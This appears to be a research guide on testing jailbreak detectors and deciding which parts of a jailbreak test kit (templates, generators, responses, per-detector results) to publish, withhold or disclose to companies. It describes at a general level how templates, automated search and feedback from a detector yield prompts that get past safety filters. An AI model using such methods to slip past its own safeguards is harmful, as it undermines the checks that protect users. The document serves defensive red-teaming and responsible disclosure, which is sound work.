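In a test with live attacks, an automated attack called TAP succeeded on 98% of the requests against Mistral 7B without a filter, according to a GPT-4 judge. Llama Guard flagged 87% of the TAP prompts and 69% of the responses, and 8% of the attacks got past both checks. If the two checks had missed attacks independently, only about 4% (13% of 31%) would have got past both. The response check was therefore less useful as a backup than its own detection rate suggests. Sanitised attacks could not have measured how often both checks missed the same attack, because harmless payloads would have produced only harmless responses.

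The detection rates for responses can be misleading because they include failed attacks. One attack on Qwen 2.5 7B never succeeded, according to the judge, and Llama Guard flagged none of the responses. That 0% may be correct, since the responses may have contained nothing harmful. The main table also contains some impossible entries, so any single cell is weak evidence. In one entry, a filter flags 84% of the responses, so at most 16% of the attacks could get past both checks, but the table reports 26%.

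Xin and colleagues did not apply the attack methods to the 417 harmless requests, so their results don't include harmless requests in attack templates, one of the four groups needed to separate the effects of template and request. A tester could add this group by applying the reusable templates to the harmless half of the dataset. For Llama Guard, the tester could then compare the flag rate with the 6% for the same requests without templates.

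## Deciding which parts of a test kit can be published

Other people can check a detector test, or repeat it on another product, only if the tester publishes enough of the test kit. A full kit might contain a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques, sanitised templates, transform code, a generator that searches for new attacks, harmful payloads, model responses and results for each product. An attacker could use some of these immediately but would have no use for others, so the tester should decide separately whether to publish each part, then check whether any become more dangerous in combination.

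### Taxonomy, transforms, payloads, responses and results

A taxonomy is usually safe to publish because it describes techniques without giving wording that anyone could paste into a chatbot. It also shows readers what a test covers. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set out a method for MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared AI benchmarks, in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They argue that tests built without a taxonomy tend to rely mostly on famous role-play templates and miss less visible techniques. They publish their taxonomy but withhold exact templates and any transform settings that would "materially increase attack capability".

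Code for Base64 or ROT13 can be published without helping attackers, since most programming languages already include it or make it trivial to write. Settings tuned until a particular detector missed the text should stay private, because they reveal a weakness in that detector. A held-out transform should also stay private, so that detector developers can't train on it.

A harmful request on its own usually contains little dangerous information, but a sanitised kit does not need it. The tester can publish the harmless replacements and the stand-in policy instead. Responses to harmful requests are the most dangerous part, because a reader can use them without jailbreaking anything. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) published model responses, but its software limits each one to 150 tokens by default, roughly 100 words, and the models are now old. A complete answer from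 a current model could reveal much more.

Publishing results for named products helps buyers, but it can also help attackers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ranked four leading models by name, based on how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. An attacker could use the ranking to choose a target but would still have to find the jailbreak.

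A grid showing which templates each detector missed is riskier. If the tester also publishes the templates, a reader can look up a product and copy wording that gets past its detector. Identifying each template in the grid only by a random number avoids this, as long as nobody can match the numbers to the texts.

### Why a placeholder does not disarm a template

The main objection to publishing sanitised templates is that attackers can supply their own payload. Removing the payload keeps dangerous requests out of the kit, but a template that makes a model answer questions it would otherwise refuse still works when someone types a harmful question into the gap. Writing that question takes a minute, whereas finding the template may have taken days.

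Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) published the templates from *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* with placeholders and encrypted their logs of prompts and responses, but released the code that builds new templates.

People who favour publication usually argue that the templates are already public, that they no longer work, or that defenders need them. Each argument is true of some templates, so the tester has to check it against the ones in the kit.

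### Templates that are already public

A lot of test material is public. Lakera, which sells a jailbreak detector, lists public collections for testing such products, including one of 79 ChatGPT jailbreak prompts and another of 45,731 adversarial prompts. It also hosts its own prompt-injection datasets, two of which have about 279,000 and 339,000 rows.

A particular template may not be in any of these collections, so the tester needs to find the same or nearly the same wording, dated before the kit's release. A copy in a private chat group or behind a forum login is weaker evidence that the template is already public than one that appears in an ordinary web search.

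Even if every template is public, the selection may reveal something new. Suppose a tester tries 2,000 public prompts on current models and publishes the ten that still work. An attacker who reads the list no longer has to run the same 2,000 trials to find them. The tester can avoid this by choosing which templates to publish on other grounds, such as date or technique, and leaving out the success rates.

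### Templates that no longer work

Chao and colleagues put 100 harmful requests into the most popular template from JailbreakChat. The template worked for 90% of them on Vicuna, an open model from 2023, and for none on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They think OpenAI probably blocked the template because it was popular. That would not explain the result for Llama 2, which is Meta's model. Llama 2 also refused more than 60% of harmless requests on the same topics, so it may have been very cautious in general.

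A template that has stopped working on one model may still work on another. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes version 0.5 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which used widely known attacks. According to MLCommons, 35 of the 39 text models received a lower grade under attack, and the share of acceptable responses fell by about 20 percentage points on average. All but one of the attack tactics lowered at least one model's score by more than 30 points.

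Some of that drop may come from mistakes by the automated judge, which had a false unsafe rate of 29.7%. The same judge scored the responses with and without attacks, but Maple and colleagues warn that its reliability may vary with the type of attack. All the models were open-weight, so the result may not apply to the best-protected commercial services. The result is still a good reason to test an old template before calling it obsolete.

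Which models to test depends on which ones people still use. A company can update a hosted model for everyone at once but can't update downloaded copies, so a template may keep working on an old open model indefinitely. This matters less because someone with a downloaded model can also retrain it to remove its refusals, and may not need a template.

### What defenders gain from shared material

Chao and colleagues make a strong case for openness. They point out that many jailbreak papers withheld their prompts, used private code or tested commercial models that later changed, so nobody could repeat the experiments. Some websites that collected jailbreaks had gone offline. Publishing the prompts gives researchers a fixed basis for comparison and developers examples for training. Two months after the preliminary release, other researchers were already using the prompts in their papers.

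Public test sets also let outsiders find mistakes. JavelinGuard, for example, could complain about a label in WildGuardTest because that dataset is public. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets*, by the AI security vendor HiddenLayer, calls public benchmarks essential for transparency and access but criticises the quality of many of them.

These benefits don't require the tester to publish everything. An AI company can train its detector on a new template received privately, and another research group can repeat the test under an access agreement. A student or small company without such an agreement depends more on public material, but older templates may be enough to learn the method and check the software.

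Chao and colleagues also argue that their prompts reveal nothing new, because most of the information requested is already available through search engines. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the 100 requests in their dataset, but not of publishing a reusable template, since an attacker can put any request into it. The argument is also weaker for models that can combine public facts into a plan that no website contains.

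### Evidence that publication would add little

Before releasing a template, a tester can use harmless requests to look for evidence of whether it would help an attacker. After searching for earlier copies, the tester can run the template on current models with a stand-in request, such as a question about ferns when the model has been told not to give houseplant advice. If the template gets no more answers than the plain request, it is probably not much use against those models. A template that gets past the ban needs more testing, since it may still fail against safety training.

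If a template fails on all 20 stand-in requests, its true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as 14%, by the calculation used earlier for perfect scores. If it fails on 100 out of 100, the limit is about 3%. An attacker who can easily try again may be satisfied with a low success rate, so 20 failures are not enough to conclude that a template no longer works.

A better experiment would measure how much the kit helps people. The tester could randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same public collections, but give the kit to only one. Each volunteer would then try to get houseplant advice from a model set up to refuse such requests. If both groups took about six hours, the kit probably added little. If the group with the kit took 20 minutes instead, the tester should not publish it. The groups should include beginners, who may gain more from a ready-made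 kit than experts do. Both groups must also be large enough for the tester to detect a difference that matters.

If old templates pass these checks, the tester could publish a random half first and ask an operator to count how often templates from each half appear in its traffic over the next few months. A larger increase for the published half would suggest that people were copying from the kit. It would not show whether they were attackers or researchers, and the count would miss copies that people had reworded.

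### Fixed lists and generators

A fixed list of 40 templates becomes less useful to attackers as companies block the templates on it. A generator that searches for working prompts can keep producing new ones. If its user can send prompts to a particular detector, the generator can also use the verdicts to find wording that the detector misses. Before release, the tester can read all 40 templates but not every prompt the generator might produce.

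Sanitising does not solve this problem. A generator used only with questions about bread may find a template that works as well with other questions, and its user can replace the bread question at any time.

In tests by Chao and colleagues, an attack that combined a hand-written template with an automated search succeeded with 90% of the requests on Llama 2, 93% on GPT-3.5 and 78% on GPT-4. The JailbreakChat template always failed on these three models. But another automated method reached only 3% on Llama 2 and 4% on GPT-4, so the tester should judge each generator by its results.

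Some generators do not search. A script that puts five harmless requests into 40 templates and applies nine standard transforms produces 1,800 prompts, and the tester can inspect them all. Publishing the script adds almost no risk beyond that of publishing the templates.

Withholding a search-based generator makes a test less useful to defenders. Chao and colleagues say a proper test of a defence needs attacks tailored to it, and that reusing attacks found on an undefended model gives only a lower limit on how often attackers could succeed. A tester who keeps the generator private can still report how many attempts the generator made and how often they succeeded. If public tools already work as well, there is less reason to withhold the generator.

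### How existing projects divide their material

The table compares four projects that have made different choices about what to release.

| Project | Public | Withheld | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Attack prompts, model responses, verdicts and test code | No comparable private set | Reproducibility and better defences |
| Promptfoo | 67 templates and several adaptive attack tools | No comparable private set | Letting developers test their own applications |
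| PINT | Test code and results | 3,007 test inputs | Preventing detectors from training on them |
| MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, version 0.5 | Method, broad types of attack and anonymous results | Attack prompts, the papers they came from and model names | Preventing misuse and protecting the benchmark |

Chao and colleagues sent their prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing them. Their repository includes prompts that search programs produced, but the project doesn't standardise the programs themselves, because researchers may need to adapt them to each defence.

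Promptfoo's documentation shows why a project's best-known component may not be its most hazardous. The 67 old templates leave out many newer techniques. For those, Promptfoo directs users to other parts of the tool, including one that uses a language model to write jailbreaks and adapt them to the target. A tester who cites Promptfoo as a precedent for publishing old templates should not treat it as evidence that publishing a generator is equally safe.

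PINT is a test set for prompt injection and jailbreak detectors. Lakera keeps the inputs private so that developers can't train on them, but researchers can ask for access. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* claims that developers have overfitted to every public prompt-injection benchmark, meaning that their detectors do better on the benchmarks than on new attacks. It gives no figures for this, and "every" is a strong claim, but the problem is plausible.

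PINT is private, but some of its inputs come from public datasets that a detector may already have trained on. Lakera says it never trains its own detector directly on PINT inputs, but some of those inputs come from its private attack database, and the detector may have trained on similar material from there. Outsiders can't check this or inspect the labels without access. Lakera expects the set to lose value over time and has a way to create new versions.

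MLCommons shares harmful requests more openly than attack wording, which is the reverse of what a sanitised kit does. Its general safety benchmark has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private test prompts in each language. At launch, MLCommons published 10% of the practice set and offered the rest on request. The requests in version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark came from that practice set, but Goel and colleagues refuse to publish the attacks or even name the papers the attacks came from.

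The attacks were already widely known, so concealing their sources probably does more to protect the benchmark than to stop attackers. Protecting the benchmark is a legitimate aim, but a tester should state it separately from preventing misuse. Otherwise, readers may think the withheld material is more dangerous than it is.

### Malware samples and exploit code

Antivirus testers have debated similar questions for decades. AMTSO does not support the public release of malware samples under any circumstances. Its paper on creating samples, adopted in 2009, gives arguments for and against several ways of making them in a laboratory. The arguments on both sides include the point that samples using previously unknown techniques "could serve as guides for malware authors", so testers should never disclose them publicly.

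A jailbreak template resembles the malware kits that AMTSO discusses, which package a payload that the user supplies, more than it resembles a finished virus. In AMTSO's debate, one side says that using such a kit always creates a new variant, and the other says that it adds no new functionality if the payload already exists. The second argument does little to justify publishing a working template, because the template itself makes the model answer.

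AMTSO's rule makes most sense for new working templates and complete attacks. It is too strict for a template that has been on public websites for three years and no longer works. AMTSO also notes that credible testers can get samples through sharing arrangements within the antivirus industry, so they still have material despite the ban on public release. A jailbreak tester who follows the rule needs a similar arrangement so that other testers can check the work.

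Software security is a closer comparison for newly discovered weaknesses. Exploit code is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, and publishing it can help defenders test whether they have fixed the flaw. Goel and colleagues argue that publishing a weakness without warning favours attackers, who can use it at once while defenders are still working on a fix. They report no measurements of attacks before and after publication, so their argument can't establish how large the advantage is or how long it lasts.

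The other side in AMTSO's debate argues that attackers may never use a new technique if antivirus companies respond early to a demonstration of it. Opponents reply that companies could waste effort on unlikely threats. Neither side gives figures, and in any case companies can respond to a demonstration they receive privately.

Measuring how publication affects attacks would be difficult even with good records. Researchers could compare attacks on flaws with and without public exploit code. But people may be more likely to write exploits for flaws that already attract attackers, which would make publication look more harmful than it is. A fair comparison would need similar flaws and a record of when attacks began, when the code appeared and when users installed the fix.

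The answer might not apply to jailbreaks anyway. Software users often have to install a fix themselves, whereas a company can update a hosted detector for all its customers at once, which gives attackers less time. But a good software patch removes the flaw, while a detector trained on one template may still miss a reworded version.

### Decisions for an invented kit

Suppose a tester has a kit with 40 templates, a program that searches for new ones, and results for three named detectors. The tester has looked for earlier copies of every template and has run each template on six current models, with 100 stand-in requests per model.

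| Part of the kit | What the tester knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of 12 techniques | It contains no attack wording | Publish |
| 25 old templates | All have been easy to find since 2023, and none defeated the ban on any model | Publish, with sources removed if they lead to harmful requests |
| 10 public templates that still work | They came from a collection of 2,000, most of which failed | Withhold, because the selection would save attackers work |
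| 5 new templates that work | The tester found no earlier copies | Withhold and tell the affected companies |
| Harmless requests and houseplant policy | Two reviewers checked them | Publish |
| Code for nine standard transforms | Equivalent code is freely available | Publish |
| One held-out letter substitution | Detector developers could train on it | Withhold while the test is in use |
| Script that fills the 25 old templates | The tester can inspect all its output | Publish |
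| Search-based generator | It found the 5 new templates | Withhold |
| 40 harmful payloads | Only the live test needs them | Withhold |
| Responses to harmful payloads | Some contain usable instructions | Withhold |
| Overall rates for the detectors | They don't identify the missed templates | Publish with product names, after telling the companies |
| Verdict on each template | It shows which wording each detector misses | Withhold for the 15 working templates |

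The decisions about the ten public templates are the least certain. The tester could reconsider withholding them if someone else published a list of the same ten or if a later test showed that they had stopped working, because withholding them would then protect very little.

The split also affects how the tester should report the results. Suppose one detector flags 24 of the 25 public templates (96%) and 8 of the 15 private ones (53%). Its overall detection rate is 80%, but anyone who repeats the test with the public kit will get 96%. The tester should report the two rates separately and say that outsiders can check only the public one without access to the private templates.

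## Disclosure, access and upkeep when a test kit is released

Before publishing a kit, the tester should give the affected companies time to respond. The tester then needs to decide how people will get the files and what they need to know to use them. The kit also needs maintenance after publication, because AI companies train on public test sets and an old template may work on a new model.

### Telling the affected companies

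The hypothetical kit contains five new working templates and a record of which ones each of three named detectors missed. Each company needs the templates that got past its own product, the product's version and settings, the date, and the exact text the tester sent. Sanitised items are usually enough. If a model has been told not to give houseplant advice but does so when the request is placed in a template, the company can reproduce the failure without handling a harmful request.

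It can be hard to know where to send the report, because bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws, often exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers faults in the company's websites and systems but not adversarial testing of its models. It gives a separate email address for jailbreaks, but Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 gives a different one, so the tester should use the address on the newest page. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI's policy on CVEs, the public reference numbers for software flaws, doesn't cover them either. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google also excludes jailbreaks from its AI reward programme but encourages people to report them.

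Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but the policy containing that promise excludes model testing, so a tester may get no reply. If a template affects several companies, Anthropic asks for a separate report to each and says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws elsewhere.

### Bounties that restrict publication

Some private programmes pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of requests, and OpenAI (2026) offers $50,000. Sanitised results would not earn either reward, because both companies want jailbreaks that get a model to answer their own biology questions.

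Both programmes also require a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in Anthropic's programme may not reveal details of the classifiers or publish a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed the problem. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covers all prompts, responses, findings and communications. A tester who joins such a programme and later publishes a kit could have trouble showing that nothing in it came from the programme. It is safer to decide before applying whether the bounty or the publication matters more.

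Confidentiality makes sense for jailbreaks that can extract dangerous biological information, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a fix works. Google takes a more open position on its AI bounties, saying in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it does not try to control which issues people disclose or how, because it values what disclosure does for the security community.

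### Agreeing a date

Companies usually want researchers to delay publication until the problem is fixed, but researchers may worry that the delay will never end. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, to prevent harm to its services and customers. But it also tells them to disclose nothing until it gives them written notice, and it sets no deadline for doing so. Its policy excludes model testing, so it is unclear whether this condition applies to jailbreaks, and the tester should ask Anthropic.

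OpenAI gives itself more freedom to publish when it finds flaws in other people's software. Its policy lets it do so if a vendor has not acted with appropriate diligence, or if the two sides disagree materially about how serious the flaw is. A tester can reasonably ask for similar terms.

The tester could propose a publication date in the first message to a company, perhaps 60 days away, and explain what would change it. They could allow another 30 days if the company shows that it is working on a fix, and publish on the original date if nobody replies. If a template still works by then, the tester should publish the detection rates and a general description of the technique but withhold the wording, because attackers could still use it whether or not the company has replied.

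When a company reports a fix, the tester should retest the detector with the original template and several reworded copies. If the detector flags the original but misses the copies, it has probably learned only the original wording, and the template should stay private.

### What a conference requires

A tester who wants to publish a paper about the kit also has to follow the conference's rules. USENIX Security is one of the main computer security conferences. For its 2027 meeting, USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) requires every submission to include an "Open Science" appendix that lists the artifacts, such as data and code, and explains how to get them. Papers are accepted only on the condition that their authors publish every artifact that can be public.

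USENIX accepts "adversarial risk" as a reason to withhold an artifact but does not define the term, so authors have to justify withholding each part of a kit. USENIX asks them to show reviewers the withheld parts if possible, and to mark which ones will stay private. For the 2026 meeting, it expected authors with ethical concerns about some artifacts to share the others publicly and permanently, and warned that it would reject papers that withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason. Secartifacts' summary of the rules, *Ethics and open science policy*, mentions the rejections but not the exception for papers with a satisfactory reason, so a tester who read only that page might think everything had to be public.

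USENIX Security has loosened its ethics rules. For 2026, authors had to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines and considered the ethics of their research, according to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*. For 2027, USENIX only encourages an ethics appendix, because it expects most papers to use established methods that need little ethical analysis. Reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds, so a paper about working jailbreaks should include the appendix.

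A tester sharing working templates would normally want a record of everyone who received them. When private files are shared with reviewers, however, USENIX requires links that don't track who opens them, so that reviewers stay anonymous. USENIX limits access to the committee members assigned to the paper and treats the files as confidential. If that isn't enough protection for the harmful payloads, the tester can leave them out and explain why in the appendix.

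The conference's timetable allows time for disclosure before papers appear. Authors may notify companies or the public during review. Papers for the second 2027 deadline are due on 26 January and appear on 11 August, more than six months later. Papers accepted in the first round can appear soon after 14 January, but authors can ask USENIX to hold them until August. The embargo rule mentions only papers, so a tester who needs to keep the files private for the same period should ask the organisers.

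Machine-learning conferences' rules on ethics and data may differ from those of USENIX and change from year to year, so the tester should read the current call for papers before promising anyone that a file will stay private.

### What GitHub allows

In March 2021, GitHub removed code that exploited ProxyLogon, a set of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail servers that Chinese state-sponsored groups were already using. After widespread criticism, GitHub revised its policy to leave exploit code up unless someone is using it directly in an active campaign (The Hacker News, 2021).

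GitHub now allows "dual-use" security research, which can help both attackers and defenders, because it considers publication educational and a net benefit to the security community. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict access, usually by requiring people to log in. It removes material only as a last resort, and owners can appeal. A jailbreak kit should include a warning in its README file and a contact address in a SECURITY.md file, both of which GitHub recommends but does not require.

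GitHub's policy doesn't fit jailbreaks very well because it concerns attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss, whereas a jailbreak may cause harm through the text a model writes. The exception for exploit research may therefore not cover every template. GitHub's permission also doesn't show that a file is safe to publish, since the company leaves that judgement to the uploader.

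### Legal protection for testers

Sending jailbreak templates to a company's detector may breach the company's terms of use, even if every payload is harmless. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI policy and research, said in a brief on seven leading developers that AI companies often block safety research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. It argued for a safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith.

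In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne lists several proposals it agrees with, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues on how outsiders should report AI flaws.

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* commits to exempting good-faith research, on a limited basis, from terms of use that would interfere with it. The company also agrees not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else brings legal action and the researcher asks for help, the company will take steps to make known that the research was in good faith.

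These commitments have limits that matter for a detector test:

- They cover only systems that the company owns or controls. If a detector sends each prompt to another company's language model, the second company has promised nothing.
- The researcher has to report the research to the company while its programme is active.
- They protect "accessing or using" an AI system to test it. Whether they also protect someone who later publishes a working template is less clear.
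- They don't explicitly guarantee that the researcher will keep their account.

A company's safe-harbour promise does not bind prosecutors. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. A safe harbour would also not provide a defence under the UK terrorism law that restricts possession of some harmful material.

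Companies choose whether to adopt the statement, and some use their own wording. The versions differ mainly in who decides whether the research was in good faith. HackerOne argues that a company should not decide this alone or withdraw protection over a later disagreement, because either side's first instinct about a particular action may be wrong. Anthropic's 2026 bounty policy leaves the decision to the company's "sole determination", and excludes jailbreaks anyway. OpenAI promised safe harbour on a 2024 version of its bounty page for research on model issues carried out under its rules, but a tester should check whether the promise still applies. The most reliable protection is written permission that names the product, the kind of prompts and the plan to publish.

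### Four forms of access

The tester can set different forms of access for different parts of the kit. Each form makes the test harder to repeat or the material harder to protect.

| Form of access | What it costs other researchers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Nothing | Anyone can copy the files or train on them |
| Approved access | Time, and some will be refused | An approved user can pass the files on |
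| Encrypted file with a published password | One extra step | It stops automated collection but not a determined reader |
| Server that runs submitted detectors | They can't inspect the items or find wrong labels | Repeated submissions reveal information about the items |

The harmless requests, the standard transforms and old templates that no longer work are suitable for open download. The tester can put a unique marker string in every file so that AI developers can find the files and remove them from their training data, but this works only if the developers search for the string.

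A tester who wants to approve access can use a site such as Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets and lets owners require users to log in and share their contact details. Requests can then be approved automatically or one by one. Automatic approval records who asked for the files but keeps almost nobody out. Individual approval is more selective, but it can favour well-known institutions over students and independent researchers, and nobody new gets access if the owner stops answering. Publishing the criteria and authorising at least two people to approve requests would help with both problems.

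Encrypting a file and publishing the password mainly helps prevent models from being trained on it by accident, because software that collects text from the web will usually save the encrypted file without opening it. If the tester gives the password only to approved users, the file becomes a form of approved access, but changing the password later does not protect copies that people have already downloaded.

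A server gives the most protection. Developers upload a detector, the server runs it on the hidden items without an internet connection, and the developers get back only the overall rates. But these rates can still reveal details of the hidden items. A developer could submit two versions of a detector that differ only in whether they flag the word "baker", and compare the scores to see whether any hidden template contains that word.

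A developer who submits repeatedly can also get a good score by luck. Suppose a hidden set has 100 templates and a developer submits 20 versions of a detector, each of which would catch 80% of such templates in the long run. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. The server should therefore limit submissions and report how many each developer has made.

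This arrangement doesn't work for a hosted detector, whose developer won't upload it. The tester has to send the hidden items to the developer, who may store and train on them. The items remain hidden from everyone else, but the developer's later results on them are less trustworthy.

### What the documentation should contain

People who download the kit will not know how the tester chose or edited the items, and they may use it to measure something it can't. The table gives a short example for the 25 old templates, each filled with a harmless request.

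| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Measuring how many of these templates a technique detector misses and how often a harm detector raises false alarms. The results do not estimate the share of real attacks a detector catches. |
| Detector type and correct verdict | A technique detector should flag all 25 templates, except two that the notes mark as doubtful under some definitions. A harm detector should pass all 25. |
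| Sanitising method | Two people replaced each request with a harmless one of similar length. They also edited three templates that hinted at the original request. |
| Known gaps | English only. No conversations, optimised suffixes or templates from after 2023. |
| Version | 1.0, released on 1 March 2027. |
| Contact | A shared email address that two people check. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | The tester will remove a template if it defeats the houseplant ban on a current model, or if anyone finds part of a harmful request in it. |

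The entry on correct verdicts probably matters most, because without it someone could count a harm detector's correct passes as misses.

If the tester withholds part of the kit, the documentation should also describe the private part in general terms, including its size, why it is private and how to request access. Readers can then understand why the published rates differ from those they get with the public files.

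### How publication ages the kit

Once the templates are public, detectors trained on them may score higher on the kit without getting better at catching other jailbreaks. This can happen by accident, because training data often includes text collected from public websites.

Keeping part of the kit private makes the effect visible. Suppose the tester has 200 old templates that are all safe to publish, releases 100 chosen at random and keeps the rest private. All variants of a template should go in the same half, or the public half will contain near-copies of the private templates. These results for successive versions of one detector are invented.

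| | At release | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Public templates flagged | 80 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
| Hidden templates flagged | 78 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The detector improved by 17 points on the public templates but only 4 on the hidden ones, so most of the larger gain probably came from training on the kit or on close copies of its templates. A tester who had published all 200 templates would have reported a large improvement.

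The private templates in the earlier invented kit can't serve this purpose. The tester withheld them because they still worked, so they differed from the public ones before any training took place. Even a randomly chosen hidden part has a weakness if its templates came from public websites. Hiding them conceals only which templates are in the test, and a developer may already have found them on those sites.

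The tester can publish a hash of the hidden file at release, to prove later that nobody has changed the file to suit a particular result. Adding a long random string to the file before computing the hash, and keeping that string private, stops other people from checking guesses about the contents.

Every release should have a number and a date, and old releases should stay unchanged, apart from withdrawals. The date helps readers judge whether a detector could have trained on the kit. A detector finished before the kit's release is unlikely to have done so, unless its developer received the templates earlier through disclosure. The documentation should record which companies received which templates, and when.

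Detection rates from two releases of a test kit are not directly comparable. If a new detector catches 75% of the templates in version 2, and an older one caught 90% in version 1, the new detector may be worse or the new templates may be harder. To find out, the tester can run the older detector on version 2. The best time to do this is the day version 2 comes out, because if the older detector is hosted, the company running it may soon switch it off.

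### Withdrawing part of the kit

Templates that failed on every model at release may work on a later one. Whenever a widely used model changes, the tester should rerun the public templates with stand-in requests and remove any that get past the ban. The tester should also remove a template if a reader finds part of a harmful request in it that both reviewers missed. A wrong label can be fixed in a corrected release, without taking the old one down.

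Withdrawing a template mainly stops the tester's own page from being the easiest place to find it, and lets careful users know to stop sharing it. Copies already made can't be recalled. The notice should give the template's number, the date and the general reason, without quoting the template or naming the model it works on. It should also state how the removal affects earlier results, for example by giving each detector's rate on the remaining 24 templates.

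Permanent archives make withdrawal harder. USENIX wants a stable link to the published files, while a tester may need to remove one of them quickly. Both aims are reasonable, since a paper is difficult to check without its data, and a template that has started working again can do harm while it stays online. To reduce the conflict, the tester can put the code, documentation, harmless requests and results in the permanent archive, and keep the templates in a separate repository that allows removal. The Open Science appendix should explain this arrangement at submission, so that reviewers can object before anyone depends on it.
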